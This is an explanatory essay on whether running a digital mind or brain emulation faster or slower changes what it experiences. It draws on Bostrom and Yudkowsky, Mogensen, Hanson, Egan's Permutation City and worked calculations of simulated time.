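# Does the speed at which a digital mind is run change what it experiences?

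## What does it mean to run a mind faster or slower?

A digital mind is a mind that exists because a program is running on a computer. Computers can run the same program quickly or slowly, so if digital minds are possible, the same stretch of mental life could take an hour on one machine and ten years on another. Philosophers and writers on future technology disagree about whether the speed would make any difference to the mind. Many think it would not, because the mind goes through the same internal states in the same order at any speed. Others agree that the mind could not tell how fast it was running, but think speed still matters, especially when the mind is in pain.

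Nobody has shown that a program can be conscious, but the debate about speed assumes that one could be, since otherwise there would be no experience to change. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, introduce the subject with the words "Suppose that an upload could be sentient". The philosopher Mogensen, in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, likewise assumes for the sake of argument that consciousness is substrate neutral, meaning that it does not matter whether neurons or silicon chips carry out the processing. A reader who doubts this can take the arguments as claims about what would be true of digital minds if there were any.

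### Programs and emulations

At any moment a running program has a state, which is the full set of values in its memory. A rule fixes which state comes next, given the present state and any input. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, write this as

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

where x(t) is the state at step t, I is the input and f is the rule. A second function, O(t) = g(x(t)), gives the output. In a program that counts sheep, the state might be the number 41, the input one more sheep, and the next state 42. The symbol t counts steps, and the formula has no term for how many seconds a step takes. The ordered list of states that a program passes through, with no record of how long each one lasted, is its state sequence. Its execution speed is the number of steps that the computer carries out per second of ordinary clock time.

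An emulation, or upload, is a digital mind made by copying the working structure of a particular brain into a program. Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe one way to make one. Technicians turn the brain into a glass-like solid, cut it into thin slices and scan the slices under automated microscopes to produce a three-dimensional map of the neurons and their connections. They combine the map with a library of neuroscience that specifies how each type of neuron and junction behaves, then run the result on a powerful computer. The upload might live in a virtual world or control a robot body. Sandberg and Bostrom stress that the engineers would need an inventory of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, but would not need to understand how the brain produces thought. Together, these rules make up f.

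In this usage, a simulation matches the outward results of the original system, while an emulation also has the same internal causal workings at some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The distinction does not depend on speed, and Sandberg and Bostrom count an emulation as successful if it behaves as the original did, "possibly with a speed difference".

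No one has emulated a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe models of the roundworm *C. elegans* that reproduce specific behaviours, and models of the whole fruit fly brain that reproduce known activity in its circuits. Researchers have also simulated networks of simplified neurons that approach the human brain in scale. As of 2025, nobody had recorded every firing of more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once, and it was unclear which biological details a faithful emulation would need.

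Emulations are the usual example in discussions of speed, because they can be compared with the original brain. Suppose that each step of the program simulates a tenth of a millisecond of brain activity. A computer running 10,000 steps a second then runs the emulation at human speed, and one running ten million steps a second runs it a thousand times faster. The economist Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, calls an emulation at a thousand times human speed a kilo-em and one at a thousandth of human speed a milli-em. He expects the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed, probably from a millionth of human speed up to a million times. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also think that a millionfold speed-up should be physically possible, since the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at only 150 metres per second, about half a millionth of the speed of light. An emulation running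 a million times faster than a human would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds.

### Physical ways to change the speed

The simplest way to slow a digital mind is to turn down the processor's clock, an oscillator that ticks at regular intervals. At each tick the circuits take up new values, signals run through them and settle, and then little happens until the next tick. A lower clock speed lengthens this wait, but the signals travel as fast as before. If they need a third of a nanosecond to settle, then at three billion ticks a second the next tick comes just as they finish. At three million ticks a second, the circuits sit unchanged for about 99.9 percent of the time. Mogensen uses this method in his main thought experiment, in which several simulations of one woman's life run at different clock speeds.

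We can also imagine every physical process in the machine slowing down in the same proportion. Signals take longer to travel, transistors take longer to switch, and any pauses stretch to match, as in a film played at half speed. In *Subjective Duration* (2013), the philosopher Geoffrey Lee imagines the reverse, with the rate of neural processing in a person's brain doubling uniformly just before an hour of pain. No setting on an ordinary computer slows everything uniformly, because the speed of a signal in a wire depends mostly on the materials around it. Uniform slowing is still a cleaner thought experiment than a slower clock, because the slow run has no extra waiting in it.

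A computer can also divide its time among programs. The operating system runs one program for a few milliseconds, keeps its state in memory while others run, and later resumes it where it left off. Bostrom and Yudkowsky mention that copies of an upload might share a computer with the original. If a hundred uploads took turns of ten milliseconds each, every one would run at full speed for ten milliseconds of each second and be paused for the other 990, so its average speed would be a hundredth of full speed.

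An emulation might change speed by moving to different hardware, as Hanson supposes, and this could combine several of these effects. All of them can leave the sequence of states unchanged. A change is a time rescaling if it alters when the states occur but not their order or the causal rules between them. The physical details may still matter to someone who thinks that an experience lasts exactly as long as the activity that produces it. On that view, lowering the clock speed might only put longer gaps between the same brief moments of experience, whereas uniform slowing would make each moment longer.

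### Clock time and subjective time

Clock time, or objective duration, is time as measured by an ordinary clock beside the computer. The clock has to be beside the computer because, according to relativity, clocks in relative motion can disagree. For this reason, Mogensen identifies the objective duration of a pain with its proper time, the time shown by an idealised clock that travels with the sufferer. A computer on a very fast spaceship might seem slow to people on Earth, but it would not count as slowed down, because the clock beside it would be slow to the same degree.

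Subjective duration is how long an experience is for its subject, in whatever sense this can differ from clock time. A dental patient who describes ten minutes of drilling as a very long ten minutes is talking about subjective duration. Lee distinguishes several things that could make the patient's remark true. The experience might involve an illusion, as when one odd picture in a series of identical ones seems to stay on the screen longer than the rest but doesn't. Different kinds of creature might consistently experience time differently, so that one second is like more time for a hummingbird than for a person without either being mistaken. Or the duration might be how long the experience seems when the subject looks back on it. Lee thinks this last property is the closest an extended experience comes to having a felt length.

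Two narrower terms cover most everyday cases. Judged duration is how long a subject believes something lasted. In an example from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, someone who thinks it is one o'clock when it is a quarter past two has probably misjudged how long lunch lasted. Felt duration is how quickly or slowly time seems to pass, as distinct from how long the subject believes it lasted. A quarter of an hour in a waiting room can seem to pass slowly even to a person who watches the clock and knows exactly how long it has been.

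Psychologists measure judged duration and felt duration with different questions. For judged duration, they ask people to estimate an interval or produce one of a given length. For felt duration, they generally ask a single question about how fast time is passing, answered on a seven-point scale from very slow to very fast, according to *Judgment of duration and passage of time in prospective and retrospective conditions*. Droit-Volet and Wearden (2016), in *Passage of Time Judgments Are Not Duration Judgments*, asked young and elderly people both kinds of question during their daily lives and found no significant relation between the answers. Emotional state and attention to the current activity predicted how fast time seemed to pass, but not the estimates of duration.

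How fast time seems to pass and how long it seems to last can even change in opposite directions. In *Dispositional Mindfulness and Subjective Time in Healthy Individuals*, people sat through empty intervals of 4 or 16 seconds. With the longer intervals, they felt time passing more slowly, but they let more time go by when asked to produce a duration, which suggests that they were underestimating it. Their verbal estimates did not change. The researchers suspect that boredom caused the feeling of slowness, so the scale may not measure the experience of time itself. The two kinds of judgment are also not always separate, since Mogensen cites work in which they become related for longer durations.

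He also notes that when people say time is passing slowly, they mean slowly compared with what is normal for them. A human, a hummingbird and a fast emulation, each perceiving the world in its normal way, would presumably all report that time was passing at a normal speed. Their agreement would not show that a minute of clock time feels the same to all three. Whether it does depends on what felt duration is, and philosophers have competing theories about that.

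Bostrom and Yudkowsky also distinguish a mistaken impression of time from a real change in what they call the subjective rate of time. A stimulant drug may make a person's thoughts race, so that more time seems to have passed than really has, which in their view is distorted time perception. The drug makes the brain jump more quickly from one thought to the next, so the person has more thoughts and spends less subjective time on each. It probably doesn't change the speed of the brain's basic computations by much. Running an upload on a faster computer is different because it speeds up every computation together.

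The contrast is useful, but it depends on measuring subjective time by the amount of basic processing. Doubling the execution speed then doubles the subjective time in each clock second by definition, which is not evidence about how the mind's experience would compare at the two speeds. Lee, for one, denies that experience has any built-in measure of its own length that could provide such evidence.

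### Three claims about speed

The arguments about speed mostly concern a closed simulation, which is a simulated mind and its simulated surroundings that receive nothing from outside while running, not even the time on an outside clock. (An upload that runs faster than a human brain and watches the physical world through a camera is a different case, because a falling mug would appear to it to drift down slowly.) Suppose that someone runs a closed simulation twice from the same starting state, once at human speed and once at a thousandth of that speed. People who say that the speed makes no difference to the mind may mean any of three things, and they often switch between them.

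They may mean that the mind cannot notice the change. This is a claim about what the mind could find out, remember or report, and it is close to a theorem about programs. It is not about consciousness, and would also hold for a simulated character with no experiences.

They may instead mean that the mind's experience is the same in both runs. This is speed invariance, the thesis that a time rescaling of a closed simulation does not change what the simulated mind experiences. The claim about noticing does not imply this thesis without a further premise about how experience is related to what a subject can tell, or about which physical facts experience depends on. The need for a further premise is easy to overlook because people normally learn about their own experiences by noticing them. Lee mentions anaesthetics that are said to leave the pain of an operation in place but prevent the patient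 from remembering it. On that account, the patient was in pain but cannot tell afterwards. The parallel with a slowed simulation is only partial, because the patient could have told during the operation, whereas the simulated mind cannot notice its speed at any point.

Or they may mean that the mind's pleasures and pains count the same, so that the slow run is exactly as good or bad for the mind as the fast one. This claim about value needs a principle about how the length of an experience affects its worth. Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose that wherever the duration of an experience matters in itself, subjective duration is what counts, though they acknowledge that they do not argue for this. Mogensen denies that the felt length of a pain matters in itself. Although he describes the fast and slow simulations in his thought experiment as containing exactly the same experiences, he finds no good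 argument that they contribute equally to welfare. If a pain is worse the longer it lasts by the clock, a simulated headache that takes a thousand hours to run is far worse than the same headache run in one hour, even though the sufferer could never tell which it was having.

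## Why could a closed simulated mind not notice a change of speed?

The argument that a simulated mind cannot notice its speed compares a fast run of a closed simulation with a slow one.

1. Both runs start in the same state and follow the same rule.
2. In a closed simulation, the present state and the rule together determine the next state.
3. Changing the speed changes when each state occurs, and nothing else.
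4. So both runs pass through the same states in the same order.
5. The state at each step determines everything that the mind remembers, believes and reports at that step, and the reading of every clock inside the simulation.
6. So at each step the mind has the same memories and beliefs, makes the same reports and sees the same clock readings in both runs.
7. To notice the speed, the mind would have to remember, believe or report something in one run that it did not in the other.
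8. So the mind cannot notice the speed.

The claim that both runs pass through the same states needs a short proof. A closed simulation has no outside input I to put into the formula x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). The light that reaches a simulated eye comes from a simulated lamp, and the lamp is already part of the state x. The formula therefore shortens to

x(n+1) = f(x(n))

where n counts the steps, so that t can stand for clock time from here on. A schedule is a list of the clock times T(0), T(1), T(2) and so on at which the computer enters each state. Call the states of the fast run x(n) and those of the slow run y(n). The runs start in the same state, so x(0) = y(0). If they are in the same state at step n, then

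x(n+1) = f(x(n)) = f(y(n)) = y(n+1)

so they are also in the same state at the next step. They therefore agree at step 1, hence at step 2, and so on for as long as the runs continue. The clock times T(n) appear nowhere in the calculation, so the result holds for any schedule, however irregular. It carries over to anything that depends only on the state, such as a memory, a spoken sentence or the position of a simulated clock's hands.

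Like this formula, a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, leaves out clock time. Mogensen points out that a Turing machine is just a rule for which configuration follows which. Its definition doesn't specify how long the machine spends in each one.

### One small machine on three schedules

Suppose a simple machine's state has three parts: a step counter, a pain flag that is either on or off, and a log. The counter goes up by one at every step, and the flag is on while the counter is at 3, 4 or 5. The machine adds one to the log after each step with the flag on, so the log ends at 3, the number of steps the pain lasted. "Pain" is only a label here, since hardly anyone thinks such a simple machine could be in pain. But a simulated mind would also have to build any record of how long a headache lasted from its own successive states.

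Now suppose the machine runs three times. In the fast run, each state lasts a millisecond, and in the slow run, each lasts a second. In the irregular run, each state lasts a millisecond except the one at step 4, which lasts an hour.

| Step counter | Pain flag | Log | Fast run | Slow run | Irregular run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | off | 0 | 1 ms | 1 s | 1 ms |
| 1 | off | 0 | 1 ms | 1 s | 1 ms |
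| 2 | off | 0 | 1 ms | 1 s | 1 ms |
| 3 | on | 0 | 1 ms | 1 s | 1 ms |
| 4 | on | 1 | 1 ms | 1 s | 1 hour |
| 5 | on | 2 | 1 ms | 1 s | 1 ms |
| 6 | off | 3 | 1 ms | 1 s | 1 ms |
| Total time with flag on | | | 3 ms | 3 s | 1 hour and 2 ms |

The log entry at step 6 is 3 in every run. But the clock beside the machine showed that the flag was on for 3 milliseconds in the fast run, 3 seconds in the slow run, and an hour and 2 milliseconds in the irregular run. The flag was on about 1.2 million times as long in the irregular run as in the fast run.

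Suppose the designer wants the log in milliseconds and has the machine write "3 ms". That entry is right in the fast run and wrong in the other two, and the machine cannot correct it. Adding a stopwatch to the program would not help, because it would be another step counter, a number that goes up as the program runs. To measure real milliseconds, the stopwatch would have to read something outside the program, such as a quartz clock on the circuit board, and the simulation would no longer be closed.

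### Why noticing would require a different state

The irregular run is the hardest case to accept, because the machine stays at step 4 for a whole hour. A person who waits an hour for a train gets bored, paces and looks at the clock, and all of this involves changes in the person's brain. Throughout the machine's pause, its counter stays at 4, its flag stays on and its log stays at 1. If the machine grew impatient or began to suspect that something was wrong, at least one of these values would have to change, and it would then have left step 4.

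A difference in speed cannot show up later in the mind's thoughts either. If a simulated woman thought "that took ages" in the slow run but not in the fast one, there would have to be a first step at which the two runs were in different states. But they were in the same state at the step before, and the same rule cannot turn one state into two different ones. So she has the thought in both runs or in neither. She may well have it in both, because a simulated mind can be bored or worried about its speed at any speed, but it does not worry more often when the worry is justified.

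Someone could tell the woman before the run that her computer is slow, and she might believe it throughout. The belief is then part of her starting state, so if the technicians start a fast computer from that same state, she will believe it there too, and she will be wrong.

One premise, that the state determines everything the mind remembers, believes and reports, goes beyond mathematics. It is hard to dispute for memories and reports, because the program stores the memories and computes the reports. It is less certain for beliefs, because a philosopher might say that a belief is partly a conscious feeling, and that two minds in the same program state could differ in that feeling. But even if the woman felt slow in this way, she would say, remember and do exactly the same things as in the fast run. The feeling could never lead her to remark on it, remember it or act on it, so few people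 would call it noticing.

Whitworth (2010), in *Simulating Space and Time*, reaches a similar conclusion with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the state of their neighbours. He imagines a game that takes twenty minutes to reach a certain state on one computer and two seconds on a faster one. A being made of cells inside the game would go through the same number of events both times, and would conclude that the same amount of time had passed. Whitworth, who speculates in the paper that the physical universe is itself a simulation, infers that simulated time depends only on the number of processing cycles. This is correct if simulated time means what the clocks inside the game show. But the example doesn't settle how long the run is for the being, because the being would draw the same conclusion either way.

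### Smooth processes and changing speeds

Brains do not obviously work in steps. The voltage across a neuron's membrane varies smoothly, and scientists describe such processes with differential equations of the form

dx/dt = f(x)

which gives the rate at which the state x is changing whenever the system is in that state. Let x(t) be the solution from some starting state, and assume that f is smooth enough for there to be only one. Now let every process in the system run at r times its original rate, so that r is 1/1000 for a thousandth of the original speed. The equation becomes dy/dt = r f(y), and its solution from the same starting state is

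y(t) = x(rt)

The chain rule confirms this, since it gives dy/dt = r f(x(rt)) = r f(y). The slowed system passes through the same states in the same order, but with r = 1/1000 it takes a thousand times as long to reach each one.

When the simulation slows down, every clock inside it slows down by the same factor. Suppose the simulated woman's pulse is 70 beats a minute by her wall clock. At a thousandth of the speed, her heart takes 1,000 outside minutes, or 16 hours and 40 minutes, to beat 70 times. Her wall clock advances one minute in that time, so she still counts 70 beats a minute.

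The woman's count stays the same because r multiplies every rate in the simulation. Mogensen remarks that if time passed more slowly, we would slow down too and presumably not notice. He adds that time might feel unusually fast or slow if our own speed did not match the speed of events around us. If the technicians slowed the woman's brain but not her heart or her clock, her pulse and the minute hand would seem to her to speed up.

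The speed can also vary during the run. Let r(t) be the speed at clock time t. The time that has passed inside the simulation is then

s(t) = ∫₀ᵗ r(u) du

The state at clock time t is x(s(t)), and the clocks inside read s(t). If the computer runs at full speed for an hour, stops for ten hours and then runs at half speed for two more, thirteen hours pass outside and two pass inside. The mind would not feel a jolt when the speed changed, because nothing in the simulation carries on at the old speed. Passengers feel a jolt when a train brakes because their bodies keep moving at the old speed while the seat slows down.

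A run can even slow down for ever. Suppose the computer runs at full speed for an hour, at half speed for the next hour, at a quarter speed for the hour after that, and so on. The simulated time approaches two hours but never reaches it, so whatever would have happened later never happens. Everything before that point happens as it would have at a constant speed, and the mind never reaches a state in which it could discover the slowdown.

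### Programs that use random numbers

A program that models a brain might use random numbers, for instance to decide whether a junction between two neurons passes on a signal. Computers usually generate these numbers with a formula that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a long series that looks random. The same seed always gives the same series. The formula's current value is part of the program's state, so the original proof still applies. Programs often take the seed from the computer's clock, but for a closed simulation someone would have to choose it beforehand.

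Some hardware produces numbers that are random in a stronger sense, by measuring electrical noise. Two runs can then diverge even at the same speed, because the rule gives only a probability for each possible next state. The probability of a whole sequence of states is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

P(x(0) → x(1)) × P(x(1) → x(2)) × P(x(2) → x(3)) × …

As long as the noise is equally random at both speeds, this product does not depend on speed. Any given thought about speed is therefore as likely in a slow run as in a fast one. If the computer's owner tosses a fair coin to choose between fast and slow, the mind has an even chance of guessing the result, whatever method it uses.

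### The conditions for the proof

The simulation has to be closed because even one reading from an outside clock could differ between the runs and make them diverge. It can still include a recording if the technicians store it with the program beforehand and play it according to the simulated clock, since the recording is then part of the starting state.

The rule also has to be the same at both speeds. Video games often draw less detail when the computer falls behind, which keeps the action at the right pace but changes what the computer calculates. If a simulation did this, its inhabitants might notice the missing detail.

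A change of speed goes unnoticed only if all the parts of the simulation slow down together. A large simulation would probably run on many processors, and one might handle a simulated kitchen while another handles the garden. If the kitchen's processor falls behind and the software doesn't make the other one wait, a cook who comes out into the garden will find that her watch is slow. Whitworth writes that an onscreen figure that slows down along with the whole screen sees no difference, but that when separate processors handle separate regions, the inhabitants can compare what they observe.

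Finally, speed must not affect how often hardware errors occur. If the processor's clock ticks too fast, the circuits may not settle in time and some values will be wrong. A very slow run leaves more time for stray radiation to flip a value in memory. Suppose this happens about once a week. An hour of simulated life at full speed will usually contain no such error, but at a thousandth of the speed the same hour takes six weeks and will contain about six. A mind that knew the usual error rate might work out that it was running slowly from how often errors appeared in its world. Computers can detect and correct most such errors, so in practice this condition is easier to meet than it sounds.

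### Egan's experiments

*Permutation City* (Egan, 1994) is a novel about minds that cannot tell how or when a computer runs them. The main character, Paul Durham, makes an upload of himself, called a Copy, to experiment on. The Copy's simulated brain runs seventeen times slower than a real one. He knows this figure in advance, but the difference shows only when he has contact with the outside. When the original Durham speaks to him over a video link, the Copy hears a high-pitched squeak, followed by a replay four octaves lower. Lowering a sound by four octaves divides its frequency by sixteen, which roughly matches the slowdown.

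Another Copy, called Peer, shares his computers with other customers. When a weather-control project buys up all the computing power for sale, Peer's program stops for more than ten hours. He learns this afterwards from a flat stretch on a graph that compares his time with the time outside. It doesn't trouble him, and he says he would be content with "one computation per year". If each computation moved him forward by a millisecond, counting to ten at one number per second of his own time would take ten thousand years outside.

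Durham also interferes with his Copy overnight. Six hours of sleep at a seventeenth of normal speed should take 102 hours. Durham cuts this to ten by shutting down part of the simulated body and taking shortcuts with most of the rest. The Copy wakes up feeling normal and is outraged when he finds out. The proof does not guarantee that he would feel normal, because Durham changed the rule as well as the speed.

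The first formal experiment keeps the seventeenfold slowdown fixed and changes how often the program produces a complete description of the Copy's brain. The Copy counts to ten repeatedly while Durham lengthens the model's time step from one millisecond to ten seconds. A second, identical Copy receives the same sights and sounds with the time step unchanged, and neither knows which of them is the control. The Copy feels sick and giddy at the thought of what may be happening to him, but the control must feel the same, because Durham finds only tiny differences between the two, and these soon die away. With the longest step, the program produces a complete description only at the beginning and end of the count, and whatever happens in between is implicit in partial results that the computer throws away. The two programs therefore do not have the same state sequence, and the Copies agree only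 because both programs solve the same equations accurately.

For the second experiment, Durham returns to one-millisecond steps and computes the ten thousand states of each count out of order. He tries reverse order, then the odd-numbered states before the even ones, then every tenth, twentieth and hundredth state, and finally a scrambled order. The Copy counts to ten normally each time, and reflects that even the most extreme reordering would be "undetectable to an isolated Copy". The Copy then asks Durham to count while the computer scrambles the Copy's states. Durham cannot do this live, because computing later states first would require knowing what the Copy would see and hear before it happened, so he uses a recording.

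The proof covers only time rescalings, which keep the states in order, so it does not apply to these scrambled runs. In the proof, the computer works out each state from the one before. To run the count backwards, Durham would have to start with the brain as it is after ten seconds, including its memories of counting. *Dust*, a critical essay on the novel, argues that nobody could calculate such a state without calculating the states that lead up to it. Egan agrees in his later commentary, *The Dust Theory*, that this would almost certainly be impossible. He suggests that the computer could first work through the intermediate states in a disguised form, by storing the data in an unusual way. But then the whole count would already have taken place in the normal order, and a sceptic could say that the Copy experienced it then.

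Egan also accepts that the experiments prove nothing, because the Copy's starting state determines what he will say at the end. Likewise, if a simulated mind reports that it felt no different at a thousandth of the speed, its report is not evidence that this is true, because it would have said the same thing either way.

### From undetectable speed to irrelevant speed

The physicist Salom (2020), in *The hard problem and the measurement problem*, states as a lemma that a computer running a closed simulation with conscious agents can be as slow as we like, because the agents can perceive time only in relation to other simulated events. The lemma is one step in a longer argument from the postulate that classical physics is enough to explain consciousness. Salom argues that if this were so, a human brain would have no more power to produce experience than writing out a very long series of digits.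 He thinks the postulate is probably false.

Salom then replaces a supercomputer with a wooden machine that carves the letters X and O in the sand. The machine simulates an android who catches his finger in a door. Some of the letters form a picture of the scene, which the machine redraws for every tenth of a second of simulated time. Each new picture might take a thousand years, which would make the simulation about three hundred billion times slower than ordinary life. Salom concludes that the sand and the wooden machine must produce the same level of experience as the supercomputer did, because they carry out the same computation and, by the lemma, speed is irrelevant.

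But the lemma covers only what the android remembers, reports and reads on his clock. It does not show that he feels the same pain at every speed, or that he feels pain at all.

Salom has other principles that might fill the gap. One is that if two agents behave alike and report the same inner states, either both have experiences or neither does. Even if this is true, their experiences might still differ. Another is that a system has the same experience whenever it goes through an identical physical process, but a fast process and a slow one are identical only if their timing doesn't matter, which is the point in dispute. He also holds that experiences happen at the same time as the physical processes they accompany. On the beach, a throb of pain that lasted one second by the android's own clock would then last ten thousand years.

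## What happens when a sped-up mind is connected to the outside world?

Writers on uploading who discuss speed usually imagine a mind connected to the physical world. It watches events through a camera, talks to people or controls a machine, and none of these speeds up when the mind does. The simulation is then open, so the mind may be able to notice how fast it is running. Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe an upload that runs a thousand times faster than the original brain and watches through a video camera as someone drops a coffee mug. The upload sees the mug fall slowly, and meanwhile finishes the morning newspaper and sends a few emails.

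### How slow the world would look

At that speed, Bostrom and Yudkowsky write, one second of clock time corresponds to 17 minutes of subjective time (more exactly, 1,000 seconds, or 16 minutes and 40 seconds). An object dropped from a height of h metres lands after √(2h/g) seconds, where g, the acceleration due to gravity, is 9.8 metres per second squared. A mug dropped from one metre therefore lands in 0.45 seconds, which is seven and a half minutes for the upload. To fall for a full second, the mug would have to start nearly five metres up.

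Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* quotes a faster example from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The mind runs at ten thousand times human speed, and a friend's teacup sinks towards the carpet "over the course of several hours". A one-metre fall would take 75 minutes of the mind's time, and the cup would have to fall almost six metres to take three hours. Bostrom's figures for mental work are more accurate. He says an emulation at this speed could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A book that takes a person ten hours would take it 3.6 seconds, and a four-hour afternoon would give it about four and a half years of its own time for the thesis.

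Bostrom and Yudkowsky calculate that a millennium would pass in eight and a half hours for a mind running at a million times human speed, though the precise figure is 8 hours and 46 minutes. Bostrom writes in his book that such a mind could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day.

The table's second and third columns give the time that passes on clocks inside the simulation, and the last column gives the time on a clock outside.

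| Speed | During one second outside | During a one-metre fall | Outside time for one simulated year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times human | 5 seconds | 2.3 seconds | 73 days |
| 1,000 times | 16 minutes 40 seconds | 7.5 minutes | 8 hours 46 minutes |
| 10,000 times | 2 hours 47 minutes | 75 minutes | 53 minutes |
| 1,000,000 times | 11.6 days | 5.2 days | 31.6 seconds |

The first row uses an estimate from *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) that human emulations would run at up to about five times real time. Each would need the computing power of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a type of AI chip, and would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. Even at this speed, an upload would see a mug fall in slow motion.

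At higher speeds, the upload would also need a faster camera. A camera that takes 60 pictures a second takes only 27 during the mug's fall. At a thousand times human speed, the upload would see each picture for about 17 seconds, so the mug would appear to hang still and then jump. The camera would have to take 60,000 pictures a second for the fall to look as smooth as ordinary video does to a person.

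Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask whether a fast upload with a four-year prison sentence should serve four years by the outside clock or by its own. At a thousand times human speed, a sentence measured by the outside clock would last 4,000 years for the upload, while one measured by its own clock would be over in 35 hours of outside time. The case leads them to the principle that subjective duration is what counts ethically.

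### How outside input reveals the speed

In an open simulation, the next state depends on what is happening outside as well as on the present state. Let I(t) be the input available at clock time t, and let T(n) again be the clock time at which the computer enters state x(n). Then

x(n+1) = f(I(T(n)), x(n))

Changing the speed changes T(n), so at step n the computer receives input from a different moment in the outside world. Suppose that each step of an upload's program covers a tenth of a millisecond of brain activity, and that someone drops a mug at step 0. At human speed, the mug hits the floor at about step 4,500. At a thousand times human speed, it has fallen only a thousandth of a millimetre by that step. So at step 4,500 one upload hears a crash, and the other sees a mug that has barely left the person's fingers. From then on the two runs are in different states, and the uploads can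 remember and report different things.

Part of the earlier proof still holds. If two runs start in the same state and receive the same input at every step, they stay in the same state, however long the steps take. Suppose two uploads start in the same state. One runs at human speed and watches a film of the falling mug, slowed down a thousandfold, while the other runs a thousand times faster and watches the mug live. Both receive the same pictures at the same steps, so they go through the same states. Each can learn from its input how fast it runs compared with the events it is watching, but not whether its computer is fast or the scene is slow.

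The upload would probably conclude that its computer was fast, because it remembers how quickly mugs normally fall, but it could be wrong. Hanson expects emulations to agree to spend some of their time in simulations that they can't distinguish from reality while inside. In such a simulation, an emulation running at human speed could watch a mug take seven and a half minutes to fall and come to believe that it was running a thousand times faster than a human. If it had no memories of falling objects or anything else that moves at a familiar rate, it might see nothing odd about the mug.

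Outside input can let a mind notice its speed, but it doesn't always. An upload whose camera points at a blank, evenly lit wall, for example, receives the same picture at every step whether it runs fast or slowly.

Pauses work the same way. ImperialViolet's *Why you should believe John* (2007) describes a computer that alternates between simulating two people, so that each runs at half speed. According to the post, stopping one simulation for a few hundred milliseconds "doesn't affect the computation at all", yet to the person inside, the rest of the world appears to speed up. These statements can both be true if the first is about the rule the program follows, which the pause doesn't change. But if the person is watching through a camera, the first picture after the pause shows a later moment than it would have without the pause. Someone whose program stopped for half a second just as a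 mug began to fall would see the mug in a hand and, at the next step, in pieces on the floor.

### A double-speed brain with single-speed hearing

Much of a 2012 dispute about fast emulations depends on whether the simulation is open or closed. In Freethought Blogs' *And everyone gets a robot pony* (2012), the biologist PZ Myers objected to the idea that engineers could make an emulated brain think faster by speeding up the computations. Brains depend on timing: signals travel differently along different nerve fibres, some cells respond to small phase differences between their inputs, and some connections strengthen or weaken depending on when signals pass through them. Myers asked how anyone could speed all this up without disrupting the interactions between the parts.

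A commenter, Andrew G., replied that the interactions are part of the simulation, so a faster computer presents no problem. Suppose one fibre takes 10 milliseconds to carry a signal to a neuron and another takes 12. In a program with steps of a tenth of a millisecond, these delays are 100 and 120 steps, so the signals arrive together if the second sets out 20 steps before the first. On a computer running a thousand times faster than a brain, those 20 steps take two millionths of a second instead of two thousandths, but the signals still arrive at the same step, and the neuron responds as before.

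Myers's worry would be justified for an electronic brain whose delays came from the physical length of its wires instead of from a program. If engineers doubled the speed of its artificial neurons but left the wires alone, signals would arrive late relative to everything else. This would not be a time rescaling, because only some processes would have sped up.

Myers answered Andrew G. with another objection. He wrote that without a sped-up model of the whole universe, the result would be "a simulation of brain running very fast in a sensory deprivation tank". This objection is about the brain's input, and it is a real difficulty for an open simulation.

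Suppose a simulated brain runs at double speed and hears through ordinary microphones. A sentence that takes three seconds to say lasts six seconds in simulated time. Voices drop by an octave, because only half as many sound waves arrive in each simulated second. Some sounds also seem to come from the wrong direction. People locate a sound partly by the delay between its reaching one ear and the other, which is at most about 0.7 milliseconds. If a sound from ahead and to the right reaches the right microphone 0.3 milliseconds before the left, the delay becomes 0.6 milliseconds in simulated time, as if the sound came from almost directly to the right. At a thousand times human speed, the brain would hear nothing. Even a shrill tone of 15,000 vibrations a second would arrive at 15 per simulated second, and people cannot normally hear anything below about 20.

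Engineers could correct the pitch and the direction by recording each sentence and playing it back at double speed. The words would then sound normal, but the upload would wait six seconds of its own time before a three-second sentence began. An upload that knew how quickly people usually reply could infer from the wait that something was running at the wrong speed.

None of these problems arises if the brain's surroundings are part of the simulation and speed up with it. A simulated friend's voice then reaches the simulated ears at its usual pitch and from the right direction. The simulation only has to include whatever reaches the upload's senses. Andrew G. agreed with Myers that simulating a brain without a body would not be enough, but thought that the body and its surroundings would be easier to simulate than the brain because they have fewer connections. Simulating the surroundings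 with classical mechanics would be enough to keep the upload sane, unless it had a physics laboratory. Crude surroundings might seem fake to the upload, but they would seem equally fake at any speed.

Andrew G. also pointed out that keeping a simulation in time with the real world is harder than letting it run as fast as the computer allows. If an upload has a camera and microphones, the computer has to finish each step just as the next input is due, whereas in a closed simulation the next input is always ready when the computer gets to it.

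### Speeds that suit the surroundings

In *Fast Em Bosses*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson considers what would determine the speed an upload chooses when it has to deal with the outside world. Physical systems often have natural periods, such as the time a limb takes to swing, and reacting much faster than the shortest of these brings little benefit. Human limbs have periods of a fraction of a second, and human reaction times are about as long. A faster mind would suit a smaller body, whose limbs swing more quickly.

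Hanson calculates that the right body for an emulation running at a thousand times human speed would be about a millimetre tall, and that gravity would seem weaker to the emulation. A person 1.7 metres tall takes 0.6 seconds to fall their own height. A body a thousandth as tall would take 0.019 seconds to fall its own height, or 19 seconds by the emulation's clock.

Conversation also works best between minds of similar speed. According to Overcoming Bias, emulations that often talk to humans would run at close to human speed, and when two emulations had very different speeds, the slower one could move to faster hardware while they talked. In the post's example, a firm has one very fast boss, and its managers run at the boss's speed during meetings. A manager would then hear the boss speak normally. If the meeting lasted an hour for the manager, running at a hundred times their usual speed,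 36 seconds would pass on the office clock.

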